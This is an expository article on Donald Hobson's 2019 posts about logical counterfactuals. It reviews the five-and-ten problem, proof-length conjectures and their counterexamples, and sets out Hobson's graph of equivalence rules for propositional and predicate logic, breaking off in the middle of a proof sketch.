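# Donald Hobson's "Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition Graphs"

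## Logical counterfactuals and the attempts to define them by proof length, up to 2019

In 2019 Donald Hobson published *Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition Graphs*, a series of three posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites for discussing AI and the theory of rational choice. The posts are about logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a provably false statement were true. Hobson planned to first rebuild formal logic so that statements are treated as similar or different instead of true or false, and proving a theorem means finding a path through an infinite graph of statements. The posts construct this graph but end before defining any counterfactuals.

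The maze is a mathematical graph, which consists of points, called nodes, and lines between pairs of points, called edges. A path is a sequence of edges that leads from one node to another. A connected component is a set of nodes that can all be reached from one another but not from any node outside the set. In Hobson's graph, the nodes are logical expressions, and an edge joins two of them when applying a rule once turns the first into the second.

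Hobson meant to base logical counterfactuals on something like proof length, the size of the shortest proof of a statement from given axioms. Work on that idea up to 2019 had mostly consisted of counterexamples. *Counterfactual Induction*, by the pseudonymous author Diffractor, starts from the same idea.

### Why an agent has to reason about provably false statements

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "If colonial powers hadn't invaded, the Americas would be very different" as an example of an ordinary counterfactual, whose premise could have been true. The premise of a logical counterfactual could not have been true under any course of events, yet some of these claims seem clearly right. If P = NP, meaning roughly that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, then much of the internet's cryptography would fail. Soares and Fallenstein point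 out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that this inference would still seem valid after someone had proved that P and NP differ.

The most pressing use for logical counterfactuals is in decision-making. A deterministic program A() running in a deterministic world will output exactly one action, which follows from its code just as the product of two numbers follows from the numbers. To choose well, the program should compare what would happen under each available action. But for every action except one, "A() outputs this action" is a false mathematical statement, which anyone with the code and enough time can refute. Soares and Fallenstein, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had a long-term practical interest in the problem. Their *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) presented decision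 theory as necessary for aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests.

Conditional probability and causal decision theory both fail to handle logical counterfactuals. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that knows it will not take action A assigns A probability zero, so P(B | A) is 0/0. Causal decision theory avoids this division by treating the action as a node in a causal diagram, cutting the node off from its causes, setting its value directly and tracing the effects. But this goes wrong when two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma. Setting one copy's move leaves the other's unchanged, although the same code cannot output two different things. The theory then recommends defection, and each copy gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get if both cooperated.

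### The five-and-ten problem

Another idea is to let the agent prove things about its actions. A formal theory has a language for writing statements, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by a rule. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Since numbers can encode programs and proofs, PA's statements can describe those too. The symbols ⊤ and ⊥ stand for the always-true and the always-false statement, and a theory is inconsistent if it proves ⊥.

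The agent could then look for proofs of the form "if I take action a, the outcome is u". But in formal logic, the implication φ → ψ is false only when φ is true and ψ is false, so a false φ implies everything. Once PA refutes "A() takes the ten dollars", it can prove that taking the ten dollars yields ten dollars, and also that it yields nothing and that it yields a million.

This breaks even a simple choice in the five-and-ten problem, where an agent that cares only about money may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the universe is a program U() that returns 10 if A() = 10 and 5 if A() = 5. The agent A() spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences that assign a payoff x to taking the five and a payoff y to taking the ten. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. One would expect it to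 find no proof with x greater than y.

The agent takes the five dollars. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it, compares 5 with 0, and takes the five. The first half of P is then true because U() returns 5, and the second half is true because A() = 10 is false and a false statement implies anything. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's theory is strong enough to prove that conditional. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. A proof of P therefore exists, and the agent finds it and takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the ten because it can prove that taking it would yield nothing, but it can prove this only because it rejects the ten.

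More careful designs do better but still have the fault. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that PA proves leads to the current outcome. When the procedure chooses its own action, it gets the best outcome that PA can prove attainable. When it evaluates another program, it can fail immediately. Suppose the program always outputs Low, and High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program does not output Med, and therefore also proves that outputting Med would yield 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it returns Med as the best option.

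Demski and Garrabrant think the difficulty mostly remains even if, as people often reply, a real agent is never certain of its own action, if only because hardware can fail. An agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof within that 95%. A counterfactual that relies on a hardware fault may also be well defined but absurd. For example, an agent might always turn left because it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would also be insane. Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally helps more, but it shows only what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when it takes that action routinely.

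### Garrabrant's conjecture

A contradiction makes everything provable, but some statements take longer to prove than others. If φ is false for complicated reasons, a proof that relies on its falsehood has to include those reasons, while a proof that works out what φ leads to can skip them. In the five-and-ten problem, deriving U() = 10 from A() = 10 only requires reading the code of U(), while deriving U() = 0 requires Löb's theorem.

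At a MIRI workshop on decision theory in early May 2015, Scott Garrabrant turned this into the conjecture that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ. He posted it on 15 May. Most people at the workshop thought it had to be wrong, but they repeatedly failed to find a counterexample and began calling it the "Trolljecture".

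Garrabrant left the conjecture informal in three respects. First, Garrabrant did not define "legitimate counterfactual consequence" and could only illustrate it with examples. "P = NP" is a legitimate consequence of "there is a fast algorithm for 3SAT" (a standard hard problem, to which all others in NP reduce), and "P ≠ NP" is not, whichever of the two is true. Second, "much shorter" has no threshold. One could ask only that some computable function mark the gap, but then no single pair of sentences could refute the conjecture, so Garrabrant suggested reading it as "half as long" for the time being. Third, Garrabrant left the proof system open, to block objections in which PA has no proof of φ → ¬ψ, a stronger theory has a very short one, and that short proof is the only reason for thinking ψ illegitimate.

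Even if true, the conjecture would have given only a sufficient condition, one that does not apply when the two proofs are of similar length. Length also may not separate honest proofs from spurious ones. Demski and Garrabrant later observed that spurious proofs can be short too. Replacing U() with an equivalent but more convoluted program lengthens the honest proof, which has to work through the convolutions, but barely lengthens the spurious proof, which bypasses them.

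### Eisenstat's counterexample

Sam Eisenstat soon found a case where the conjecture gives the wrong answer, and wrote it up in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. It needs two short programs that refer to each other:

- U() returns 5 if A() is anything other than 1. If A() = 1, it returns 10 when PA is consistent and 0 when PA is inconsistent.
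- A() returns 1 if PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 10. Otherwise it returns 2.

PA proves that action 1 yields 0, even though it seems clear that action 1 would yield 10, since PA is consistent. The proof inside PA starts from the assumption that A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0.

1. If PA were inconsistent, action 1 would have paid 0. So PA is consistent.
2. A() returns 1 only when its search succeeds. So PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 10.
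3. PA can check that this proof exists and that A() will act on it. So PA proves A() = 1.
4. If PA also proved A() = 1 → U() = 0, it would prove both that U() is 10 and that U() is 0, against step 1. So PA does not prove it, which is the same as saying that "A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0" is consistent with PA.

PA plus the supposition has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a theory can do that only if it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the supposition, which means PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 0.

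In the other direction there is no proof at all. PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency, and if it were inconsistent the agent's search would trivially succeed, the agent would take action 1 and it would get 0. So PA does not prove A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0. A finite proof is much shorter than a nonexistent one on any reading of "much", and by the conjecture the agent would get 0 if it took action 1. By the same token, arithmetic itself would turn out inconsistent. (The agent in fact takes action 2 and collects 5.)

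Eisenstat caps the agent's search at proofs of length n to answer a possible objection, that the comparison involves a proof that doesn't exist. PA can then prove both implications. The counterintuitive one has a proof whose length grows only logarithmically in n. Any proof of the intuitive one must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1.

The example comes close to what Garrabrant had wanted to exclude. With the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA has a proof of A() = 1 → U() = 10 that takes only a few lines, which is surely part of why 10 looks right. A defender of the conjecture could go further and argue that relative to PA, which cannot prove its own consistency, the agent really does control whether arithmetic is consistent. But not knowing whether arithmetic is consistent should leave the payoff undecided between 0 and 10, and the conjecture gives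 0.

Eisenstat locates the problem in step 2, where the argument goes from the action back to its cause: the agent took action 1, so the proof search must have succeeded. This inference is logically valid, but it is not what people mean when they ask what would happen if the agent took action 1. In a causal diagram, cutting the links between an action and its causes prevents such inferences. Eisenstat concludes that logic does not yet have a good analogue of this cut.

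The trap also arises outside this pair of programs. Benja Fallenstein pointed to a problem where action 2 yields 5 and action 1 yields 10, unless it is provable that the agent does not take action 1, in which case action 1 yields 0. For an agent of a standard proof-searching design, PA again proves that action 1 yields 0. *Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Eisenstat, illustrates such cases with a troll that blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason.

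### A score from inconsistent axioms

After a later MIRI workshop Patrick LaVictoire, who had worked on the idea there with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell, proposed a repair in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*. Instead of comparing two implications, one adds the false premise to the axioms and accepts that they are now inconsistent. Let S be the resulting set of axioms and d(φ) the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, or infinity if there is none. The score of φ, which LaVictoire calls a valuation, is

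ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(φ) + d(¬φ)).

If S is consistent, the score is 1 when S proves φ and 0 when it proves ¬φ. If S is inconsistent, it proves both, and the score depends on the relative lengths of the two proofs. For example, if the proof of φ takes 100 symbols and the proof of ¬φ takes 9,900, φ scores 0.99.

On Eisenstat's example this gives the intuitive answer, provided S also contains the consistency of PA. Given "A() = 1" and "PA is consistent", U() = 10 follows directly from the code of U(). A proof of U() = 0 is longer, because it has to prove Gödel's second theorem, show that the agent would have taken action 2 if PA were consistent, and use the resulting contradiction with "A() = 1". LaVictoire conjectured more generally that, for agents and universes that can be described in provability logic, the correct counterfactual payoffs are the ones with high scores when PA is strengthened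 with enough layers of consistency axioms and "A() = a" is added.

The score behaves only partly like a probability. If two payoffs can quickly be proved different, they cannot both score much above 2/3 for the same action. The scores of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" add up to roughly the score of φ if φ, ψ or one of their negations has a proof far shorter than the shortest proof of ⊥. Otherwise the sum can differ substantially from the score of φ. LaVictoire sketches a case where φ scores about 0.67 and the other two scores add up to at least 0.79.

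The score can distinguish more between statements when the shortest proof of a contradiction is longer. If the shortest proof of ⊥ from S has length N, every score falls between 1/(N+2) and (N+1)/(N+2). LaVictoire thought this might be a virtue. A mathematician can say a good deal about a world where Fermat's Last Theorem fails, since the refutation is very long, but almost nothing about one where 1 + 1 = 3. Naive set theory fits this pattern less well, because the proof of its contradiction, Russell's paradox, is short, yet mathematicians reasoned sensibly within the theory before anyone noticed the paradox.

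A comment under the post raises a worry that seems more serious. Mathematicians routinely add proven theorems to their axioms, which changes proof lengths but not what is provable. If Gödel's second theorem is already an axiom, the contradiction in Eisenstat's example is much easier to reach, so the counterfactual depends on which axioms someone chose when writing down the theory.

Another of Eisenstat's examples, which LaVictoire reports and accepts, refuted the revised conjecture. It works even if S contains the stronger axiom that everything PA proves is true. The example uses an arithmetical statement X that is unrelated to the decision and so hard to settle that neither X nor ¬X has a proof shorter than some length L. Action a yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and any other action yields 5. The agent takes a if PA has a proof shorter than L that a yields 10, and otherwise takes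 b. It takes b, because a short proof that a yields 10 would more or less be a short proof of X.

If we add the premise that the agent takes a, the agent's code implies that PA has a short proof that a pays 10. What PA proves is true, so a pays 10. This argument takes only a few lines and works whether X is true or false. A proof that a pays 0 would have to establish ¬X, which is hard by design. So the score of "a pays 10" is close to 1 even when X is false and a would have paid nothing. The fault is the same as before, since the argument reasons from the action back to the mathematics that would have produced it.

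One participant in the discussion under LaVictoire's post at first found the conclusion that a yields 10 quite acceptable. The participant later conceded that this kind of backward inference had refuted the original conjecture, but still preferred the revised conjecture to any rival, because an agent sometimes needs to reason backwards a little. If another program decides by checking the same mathematical fact, the agent can work out what that program does only by inferring the fact from its own action, and then the program's action from the fact.

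Eisenstat was more pessimistic, saying in a conversation reproduced under *A new proposal for logical counterfactuals* that there was "nothing deep" about the second counterexample, because statements that are hard to evaluate are easy to find. On this view, the revised conjecture is an attempt to capture a sense in which some mathematical facts come before others, with easy facts counting as early, so that influence could run only from earlier facts to later ones. Eisenstat doubted that such an order exists, since it seems absurd that 417 × 596 = 248532 should come either before or after 251 × 622 = 156122. The only causal network over logical statements that Eisenstat could offer puts the agent's decision first, lists all other statements after it in any order, and lets each statement influence every later one. This network works wherever the proof-searching procedure that Soares and Fallenstein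 describe works, but it fails on the counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture, because it treats whatever provably follows from the agent's action as an effect of that action.

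## Part 1: propositional logic as a graph of equivalent statements

The first part of *Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs*, published on 22 August 2019, rebuilds propositional logic as a basis for the planned counterfactuals. Propositional logic uses ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or", in the sense of "one or both") and ¬ ("not") to combine statements. The simplest are primitive statements p, q, r and so on, which are treated as having no internal structure. The implication α → β is shorthand for ¬α ∨ β.

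### Ten rules

Hobson uses ten equivalence rules instead of the usual axioms and inference rules. Each lets either of two expressions replace the other anywhere inside a statement. The Greek letters in the rules stand for any statements.

1. α ≡ ¬¬α. Two negations cancel.
2. α ∧ β ≡ β ∧ α. The order of an "and" does not matter.
3. (α ∧ β) ∧ γ ≡ α ∧ (β ∧ γ). The bracketing of an "and" does not matter.
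4. ¬α ∧ ¬β ≡ ¬(α ∨ β). Denying each of two statements is the same as denying that at least one holds.
5. α ∧ ⊤ ≡ α. Adding something always true changes nothing.
6. ¬α ∨ α ≡ ⊤. Every statement is either false or true.
7. ⊥ ≡ ¬⊤. The always-false statement is the negation of the always-true one.
8. α ∧ (β ∨ γ) ≡ (α ∧ β) ∨ (α ∧ γ). "And" distributes over "or", as multiplication does over addition.
9. ⊥ ∧ α ≡ ⊥. An "and" with a false part is false.
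10. α ≡ α ∧ α. Repeating a statement adds nothing.

Hobson suggests picturing a statement as a tree, with its main connective at the root and its primitive statements at the tips. Each rule then edits a small part of the tree. Rule 2 swaps the two branches under an ∧, and rule 10 copies a branch or merges two identical ones. Hobson says rule 5 creates and deletes arbitrary branches, which is slightly imprecise. Rule 5 only adds or removes a ⊤, which rule 6 can then expand into ¬α ∨ α for any α.

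Hobson's other picture is the infinite graph, in which each node is a whole statement and each edge is an edit. For example, Rule 2 joins (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬q to ¬q ∧ (p ∨ q). The graph has many loops because edits to different parts of a statement can happen in either order. Starting from p ∧ q, one can double-negate p and then q, or q and then p, and reach ¬¬p ∧ ¬¬q either way.

Ordinary proofs do not fit into such a graph because their main inference rule, modus ponens, derives β from two premises, α and α → β, whereas an edge has only one starting point. Drawing one edge from each premise would not help. As Bunthut points out in a later post, *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, several edges leading into a statement more naturally mean that there are several ways to infer it. A commenter there proposed either using hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes,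 or combining the premises into one. Hobson's construction combines them in a single long "and" of everything established so far, and each step rewrites part of it.

Every rule works in both directions, so the edges need no arrows and the rules can safely be applied to any part of a statement. A one-way rule from p ∧ q to p would be sound for a whole statement but not under a negation, because ¬(p ∧ q) does not imply ¬p. Bruscoli and Guglielmi (2007), in *On the Proof Complexity of Deep Inference*, study an earlier kind of proof system whose single-premise rules also apply at any depth. Some of those rules are one-way, which is safe because the system's formulas allow negation only on individual variables.

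### From an axiom to ⊤

Hobson works through one example in full, the standard axiom α → (β → α). Written out for p and q, it is ¬p ∨ (¬q ∨ p). He turns each "or" into an "and", brings p and its negation together, and simplifies their conjunction to false.

| Edge | Statement reached | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| start | ¬p ∨ (¬q ∨ p) | |
| 1 | ¬¬(¬p ∨ (¬q ∨ p)) | 1 |
| 2 | ¬(¬¬p ∧ ¬(¬q ∨ p)) | 4 |
| 3 | ¬(¬¬p ∧ (¬¬q ∧ ¬p)) | 4 |
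| 4 | ¬(¬¬p ∧ (q ∧ ¬p)) | 1 |
| 5 | ¬(¬¬p ∧ (¬p ∧ q)) | 2 |
| 6 | ¬((¬¬p ∧ ¬p) ∧ q) | 3 |
| 7 | ¬(¬(¬p ∨ p) ∧ q) | 4 |
| 8 | ¬(¬⊤ ∧ q) | 6 |
| 9 | ¬(⊥ ∧ q) | 7 |
| 10 | ¬⊥ | 9 |
| 11 | ¬¬⊤ | 7 |
| 12 | ⊤ | 1 |

Hobson writes the last two edges as one step and cites only rule 7, but going from ¬⊥ to ⊤ also takes rule 1.

The distance between two statements is the number of edges on the shortest path between them, so a path like this gives only an upper limit. Edge 4 is unnecessary because it simplifies ¬¬q to q, and rule 9 later deletes that part of the statement whatever it is. Skipping edge 4 gives a path of 11 edges, and there may be shorter ones.

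### Recovering modus ponens

Modus ponens becomes the equivalence of p ∧ (p → q) and p ∧ q. The premise p has to stay because q alone is weaker, so no sequence of two-way steps could lead from q back to p ∧ (p → q).

| Edge | Statement reached | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| start | p ∧ (¬p ∨ q) | |
| 1 | (p ∧ ¬p) ∨ (p ∧ q) | 8 |
| 2 | (¬¬p ∧ ¬p) ∨ (p ∧ q) | 1 |
| 3 | ¬(¬p ∨ p) ∨ (p ∧ q) | 4 |
| 4 | ¬⊤ ∨ (p ∧ q) | 6 |
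| 5 | ¬¬(¬⊤ ∨ (p ∧ q)) | 1 |
| 6 | ¬(¬¬⊤ ∧ ¬(p ∧ q)) | 4 |
| 7 | ¬(⊤ ∧ ¬(p ∧ q)) | 1 |
| 8 | ¬(¬(p ∧ q) ∧ ⊤) | 2 |
| 9 | ¬¬(p ∧ q) | 5 |
| 10 | p ∧ q | 1 |

The first four edges split the statement into two cases and reduce the impossible one, p ∧ ¬p, to ¬⊤. The other six remove the ¬⊤.

### Every tautology is reachable from ⊤

A tautology is a statement that is true whichever of its primitive statements are true. Hobson's main theorem is that a path leads from ⊤ to every tautology. The proof converts an ordinary proof into a path. One standard system for propositional logic has modus ponens and three axiom patterns:

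- α → (β → α)
- (α → (β → γ)) → ((α → β) → (α → γ))
- (¬α → ¬β) → (β → α)

Suppose an ordinary proof in this system has lines s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, where sₙ is the tautology. The path starts at ⊤ and builds the conjunction s₁ ∧ s₂ ∧ … ∧ sₙ one line at a time.

1. If the next line is an axiom, rule 5 attaches a ⊤ to the conjunction, and the path for that axiom, run backwards, turns the ⊤ into the axiom.
2. If the next line follows by modus ponens from sⱼ and sⱼ → sᵢ, rule 10 copies the implication. Rules 2 and 3 move one copy next to sⱼ, and the ten-edge path turns sⱼ ∧ (sⱼ → sᵢ) into sⱼ ∧ sᵢ. Rules 2 and 3 then move sᵢ to the end.
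3. After the last line, the conjunction holds the tautology and also all the working. Rule 10 makes a second copy of the tautology. Every earlier step then runs in reverse on the original conjunction, leaving the copy untouched, until the original has shrunk back to ⊤. What remains is ⊤ ∧ sₙ, and rules 2 and 5 remove the ⊤.

Bruscoli and Guglielmi use the same growing conjunction to show that their system can reproduce ordinary proofs, but they have a one-way rule that replaces any statement with ⊤, so they can discard the working at once. Hobson has no such rule and has to undo the working step by step, which roughly doubles the length of the path. Rearranging the conjunction adds more length, because each swap takes edges of its own in Hobson's graph, while Bruscoli and Guglielmi count any amount of reordering and rebracketing as one step. An ordinary proof of n lines therefore becomes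 a path whose length grows at most like n².

Hobson draws two corollaries. If s follows from p, q and r, then p ∧ q ∧ r ≡ p ∧ q ∧ r ∧ s. The implication from p ∧ q ∧ r to s is a tautology, so it can be attached to p ∧ q ∧ r as in step 1, and the modus ponens path then converts it into s. The graph can therefore represent one-way implication even though its edges have no direction, because α implies β exactly when a path joins α to α ∧ β. If β also implies α, the path continues to β, so any two statements that imply each other are connected.

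The other corollary is that every contradiction k is reachable from ⊥. Since ¬k is a tautology, there is a path from ⊤ to ¬k. Applying the same steps inside a negation gives a path from ¬⊤ to ¬¬k, so ⊥ ≡ ¬⊤ ≡ ¬¬k ≡ k.

### The two axioms Hobson skipped

The proof has a gap, because it needs a path from ⊤ to all three axiom patterns and Hobson only gives the first. For the others Hobson writes "similarly", and adds that if they can't be proved, one should make them extra rules. The ten rules are in fact enough. The third pattern takes only five edges:

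- ¬(¬¬p ∨ ¬q) ∨ (¬q ∨ p), the axiom written out
- ¬(p ∨ ¬q) ∨ (¬q ∨ p), by rule 1
- (¬p ∧ ¬¬q) ∨ (¬q ∨ p), by rule 4
- (¬¬q ∧ ¬p) ∨ (¬q ∨ p), by rule 2
- ¬(¬q ∨ p) ∨ (¬q ∨ p), by rule 4
- ⊤, by rule 6

The second pattern is longer, but a general argument covers it along with every other tautology. The argument uses Boolean algebras, which are collections of objects with operations that obey the same laws as "and", "or" and "not". Huntington (1904), in *Sets of Independent Postulates for the Algebra of Logic*, reduced those laws to a short list. Apart from some conditions on the collection itself, it consists of four pairs, and Hobson's rules 2, 5, 6 and 8 supply one member of each. The four missing laws are:

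- α ∧ ¬α ≡ ⊥. Rules 1, 4, 6 and 7 lead from α ∧ ¬α through ¬¬α ∧ ¬α, ¬(¬α ∨ α) and ¬⊤ to ⊥.
- α ∨ β ≡ β ∨ α. Rules 1 and 4 turn α ∨ β into ¬(¬α ∧ ¬β), where rule 2 can swap the parts.
- α ∨ ⊥ ≡ α. The same conversion gives ¬(¬α ∧ ¬⊥). Since ¬⊥ is equivalent to ⊤, rule 5 removes it, and ¬¬α is left.
- α ∨ (β ∧ γ) ≡ (α ∨ β) ∧ (α ∨ γ). This is rule 8 after converting each "or" into an "and" and vice versa.

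None of these derivations uses rules 3, 9 or 10, and Huntington proves all three as theorems. Hobson's other seven rules would therefore connect exactly the same statements without these three, which only provide shortcuts.

We can treat each connected component as a single object. To combine two components with ∧, we join any statement from one with any statement from the other. The choice of statements doesn't affect which component results, because the rules apply inside statements. The same is true for ∨ and ¬. The components then obey Huntington's laws, so they form a Boolean algebra. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mathematics of Boolean Algebra*, an equation holds in every Boolean algebra if and only if it holds in the one whose only elements are true and false. If φ is a tautology, the equation φ = ⊤ holds there, so it also holds among the components, which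 means that φ and ⊤ lie in the same component.

This argument closes the gap by proving Hobson's theorem without converting any proofs. Hobson's own argument is still useful because it bounds the length of the path by the length of an ordinary proof.

### Counting the components

By the same reasoning, a path connects any two logically equivalent statements, meaning statements that have the same truth value for every combination of truth values of their primitive parts. None of the ten rules changes a statement's truth value, so no path connects statements that aren't equivalent. Each connected component of the graph is therefore exactly one class of logically equivalent statements.

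With one primitive statement p, the graph has four components, one each for ⊤, ⊥, p and ¬p. With two primitive statements there are four combinations of truth values, and a statement can be true or false in each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 components. With n primitive statements there are 2^(2^n) components. Every component contains infinitely many statements, because one can keep adding double negations.

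### What distance adds

Logicians call the algebra of components the Lindenbaum–Tarski algebra. Its elements are classes of provably equivalent sentences. Hobson's graph contains all the information in that algebra, plus the routes between sentences within each class.

Logical counterfactuals need that extra information. In the algebra, all contradictions are the same element, so every false premise has the same consequences. In the graph, a path also connects any two contradictions, but these paths differ in length.

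Distance is the number of steps in a proof, regardless of how many symbols the proof contains. Rule 6 puts ¬α ∨ α one edge from ⊤ even if α is a million symbols long. Bruscoli and Guglielmi call the number of steps in a derivation its length and the number of symbols, excluding connectives, its size.

Distance, like proof length, depends on the starting rules. For example, adding a tautology as an eleventh rule puts it one edge from ⊤. But if two finite lists of rules produce the same components, switching lists changes distances by at most a constant factor, because each rule on one list corresponds to a path of fixed length under the other. For the size of ordinary proofs, Bruscoli and Guglielmi cite Cook and Reckhow's looser result that a proof in one standard system can be translated into another with the same connectives with at most polynomial growth.

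Even a constant factor can matter when a definition compares two distances. If a statement is 40 edges from a premise and its negation is 60 edges away, a different list of rules for the same logic could reverse the order by changing distances by up to a factor of two.

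## Parts 2 and 3: other theories as graphs, and when two theories count as the same

The ten propositional rules treat p and q as having no internal structure, so they cannot connect statements based on their content about numbers or programs. In Part 2, published on 31 August 2019, Hobson extends the graph to theories with such content. In Part 3, published on 5 September, Hobson considers when two theories differ only in how they are written. The dates come from the *Counterfactuals* index page on GreaterWrong, a LessWrong mirror, which lists no comments on either part.

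### Types and arithmetic

Part 2 gives every expression a type. A theory of the natural numbers has two types, one for statements and one for numbers. Each symbol takes a fixed number of inputs of fixed types and produces an output of a fixed type. For example, ∧ takes two statements and < takes two numbers, and both produce a statement. Since 3 < 7 is a statement, it can appear wherever p could, and all the propositional rules apply to it.

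Further rules deal with the numbers themselves. Let S mean "the number after", so that 3 is shorthand for SSS0. Hobson suggests four rules for <:

- Sα < Sβ ≡ α < β
- α < 0 ≡ ⊥
- 0 < Sα ≡ ⊤
- ¬(α < β) ≡ β < Sα

Applying the first rule three times turns 3 < 7 into 0 < 4, which the third rule turns into ⊤. The same three steps turn 7 < 3 into 4 < 0, which the second rule turns into ⊥.

### Substitution as a symbol

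General claims about numbers need variables, and using a general claim means putting a particular number in place of a variable. Logic textbooks usually treat this as something the person writing the proof does to a formula. In Hobson's graph every change has to be an edge, so substitution becomes a symbol of the theory. Sub(X, 5, α) stands for α with 5 in place of X, and these rules carry it out one symbol at a time:

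- Sub(X, δ, α + β) ≡ Sub(X, δ, α) + Sub(X, δ, β)
- Sub(X, δ, X) ≡ δ
- Sub(X, δ, Sα) ≡ S(Sub(X, δ, α))
- Sub(X, δ, 0) ≡ 0

Hobson's example is Sub(X, 5, 3 + X), which should come to 8.

| Edges | Expression reached | Step |
|---|---|---|
| start | Sub(X, 5, 3 + X) | |
| 1 | Sub(X, 5, 3) + Sub(X, 5, X) | Sub moves inside the sum |
| 2 | Sub(X, 5, 3) + 5 | 5 replaces X |
| 3–5 | SSS(Sub(X, 5, 0)) + 5 | Sub moves past the three S's in 3 |
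| 6 | 3 + 5 | Sub disappears at 0 |
| 7–11 | SSSSS(3 + 0) | the five S's in 5 move out of the sum |
| 12 | 8 | adding 0 changes nothing |

The last six edges need rules for addition, which Hobson leaves out. The usual ones are α + 0 ≡ α and α + Sβ ≡ S(α + β), as in Bergstra and Tucker's *Algebraic specifications of computable and semicomputable datatypes* (1986).

Hobson also gives no rule for variables that a substitution should leave unchanged. Sub(X, 5, Y) should equal Y, but a general rule for any two variables would also apply when both are X. Sub(X, δ, X) would then equal both δ and X, so every number would be connected to X and therefore to every other number. The theory needs either a separate rule for each pair of different variables or a way to build variables from simpler symbols so that finitely many rules are enough to distinguish them.

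### Predicate logic

Predicate logic extends propositional logic with equality and ∀ ("for all"). Hobson turns its axioms into rules by making each one equivalent to ⊤. He also adds the rule ∀(X, ⊤) ≡ ⊤. With this rule, one can prove a general statement ∀(X, φ) by turning ⊤ into ∀(X, ⊤) and then rewriting the inner ⊤ until it becomes φ.

Hobson believes that these rules "or something like" them produce predicate logic, and that more symbols and rules can produce any first-order theory, meaning one stated in predicate logic. He gives the intuition but no proof. The lecture notes *Logical Axioms* (2006) give a standard list of axioms to compare with Hobson's. In the table, a variable x is free in α if it occurs in α outside the scope of any ∀x.

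| Standard axiom | Hobson's version |
|---|---|
| every tautology | follows from the ten propositional rules |
| ∀x α implies α with a term t in place of x, if no quantifier in α captures a variable of t | present, without the condition |
| ∀x(α → β) → (∀x α → ∀x β) | present |
| α → ∀x α, if x is not free in α | absent |
| x = x | present |
| if x = y, then y can replace x in α | present, with an apparent slip |

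Hobson's version of the replacement axiom, in the bottom row, mistakenly starts from α = β, for any two expressions α and β, instead of from X = Y. Read literally, with 0 for both α and β, it would make "X = 0" and "Y = 0" equivalent for all numbers X and Y.

The missing condition also matters, because without it a true statement can yield a false one. The statement ∀x ¬∀y (x = y) means that no number equals every number, which is true. Substituting y for x gives ¬∀y (y = y), which is false because the quantifier captures the new y. Hobson never gives the rule for moving Sub past ∀, which would have to rename variables to prevent this.

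The absent axiom looks trivial, since it only allows a quantifier that does nothing, but the other axioms don't imply it. To see this, imagine that some statements are true on Monday and false on Tuesday, and read ∀(X, φ) as "φ holds for every X on both days". With the slip corrected and captures prevented, all of Hobson's axioms are true on this reading. But if p is true only on Monday, then on Monday p is true and ∀(X, p) is false. So no path can connect p → ∀(X, p) to ⊤. One more rule fills the gap:

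Sub(X, 0, φ) → ∀(X, Sub(X, 0, φ)) ≡ ⊤

Substituting 0 for X leaves no free X, so the rule applies only where the quantifier really does nothing.

With these repairs, there is good reason to share Hobson's belief. Tourlakis (1998), in *On the Soundness and Completeness of Equational Predicate Logics*, built predicate logic around the replacement of equals by equals and proved the result sound and complete, meaning that it proves exactly the valid formulas. Two of its other rules amount to following a path. One passes from A ≡ B and B ≡ C to A ≡ C, and the other from A and A ≡ B to B. One of its axioms is already an equivalence, A ∨ ∀x B ≡ ∀x(A ∨ B) for x not free in A. Setting B to ⊥ gives the axiom that Hobson's list lacks.

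Sub also makes Peano arithmetic more compact. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property φ that can be written in its language. In Hobson's notation a single rule could cover them all:

(Sub(X, 0, φ) ∧ ∀(X, φ → Sub(X, SX, φ))) → ∀(X, φ) ≡ ⊤

### Finitely many rules for any computable theory

Part 2 ends with a more general theorem about recursively enumerable equivalence relations. For these, a program can list every pair of equivalent expressions, though it may never be able to confirm that a pair is not equivalent. If equivalent expressions can also replace each other inside larger ones, then finitely many rules and extra symbols are enough to make the equivalences hold.

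Hobson outlines a proof that works by simulating a Turing machine inside the graph. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a head that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time.

1. Strings of 0s and 1s become expressions of a new type. The string 0110 is 0(1(1(0(end)))). Further symbols pack two strings into one without losing track of where the first ends. To do this, they turn 01 into 00110, which consists of two 0s for its length, a 1 as a separator, and the string reversed.
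2. Every expression of the original theory gets a string as its code, and a symbol Conv turns the code back into the expression.
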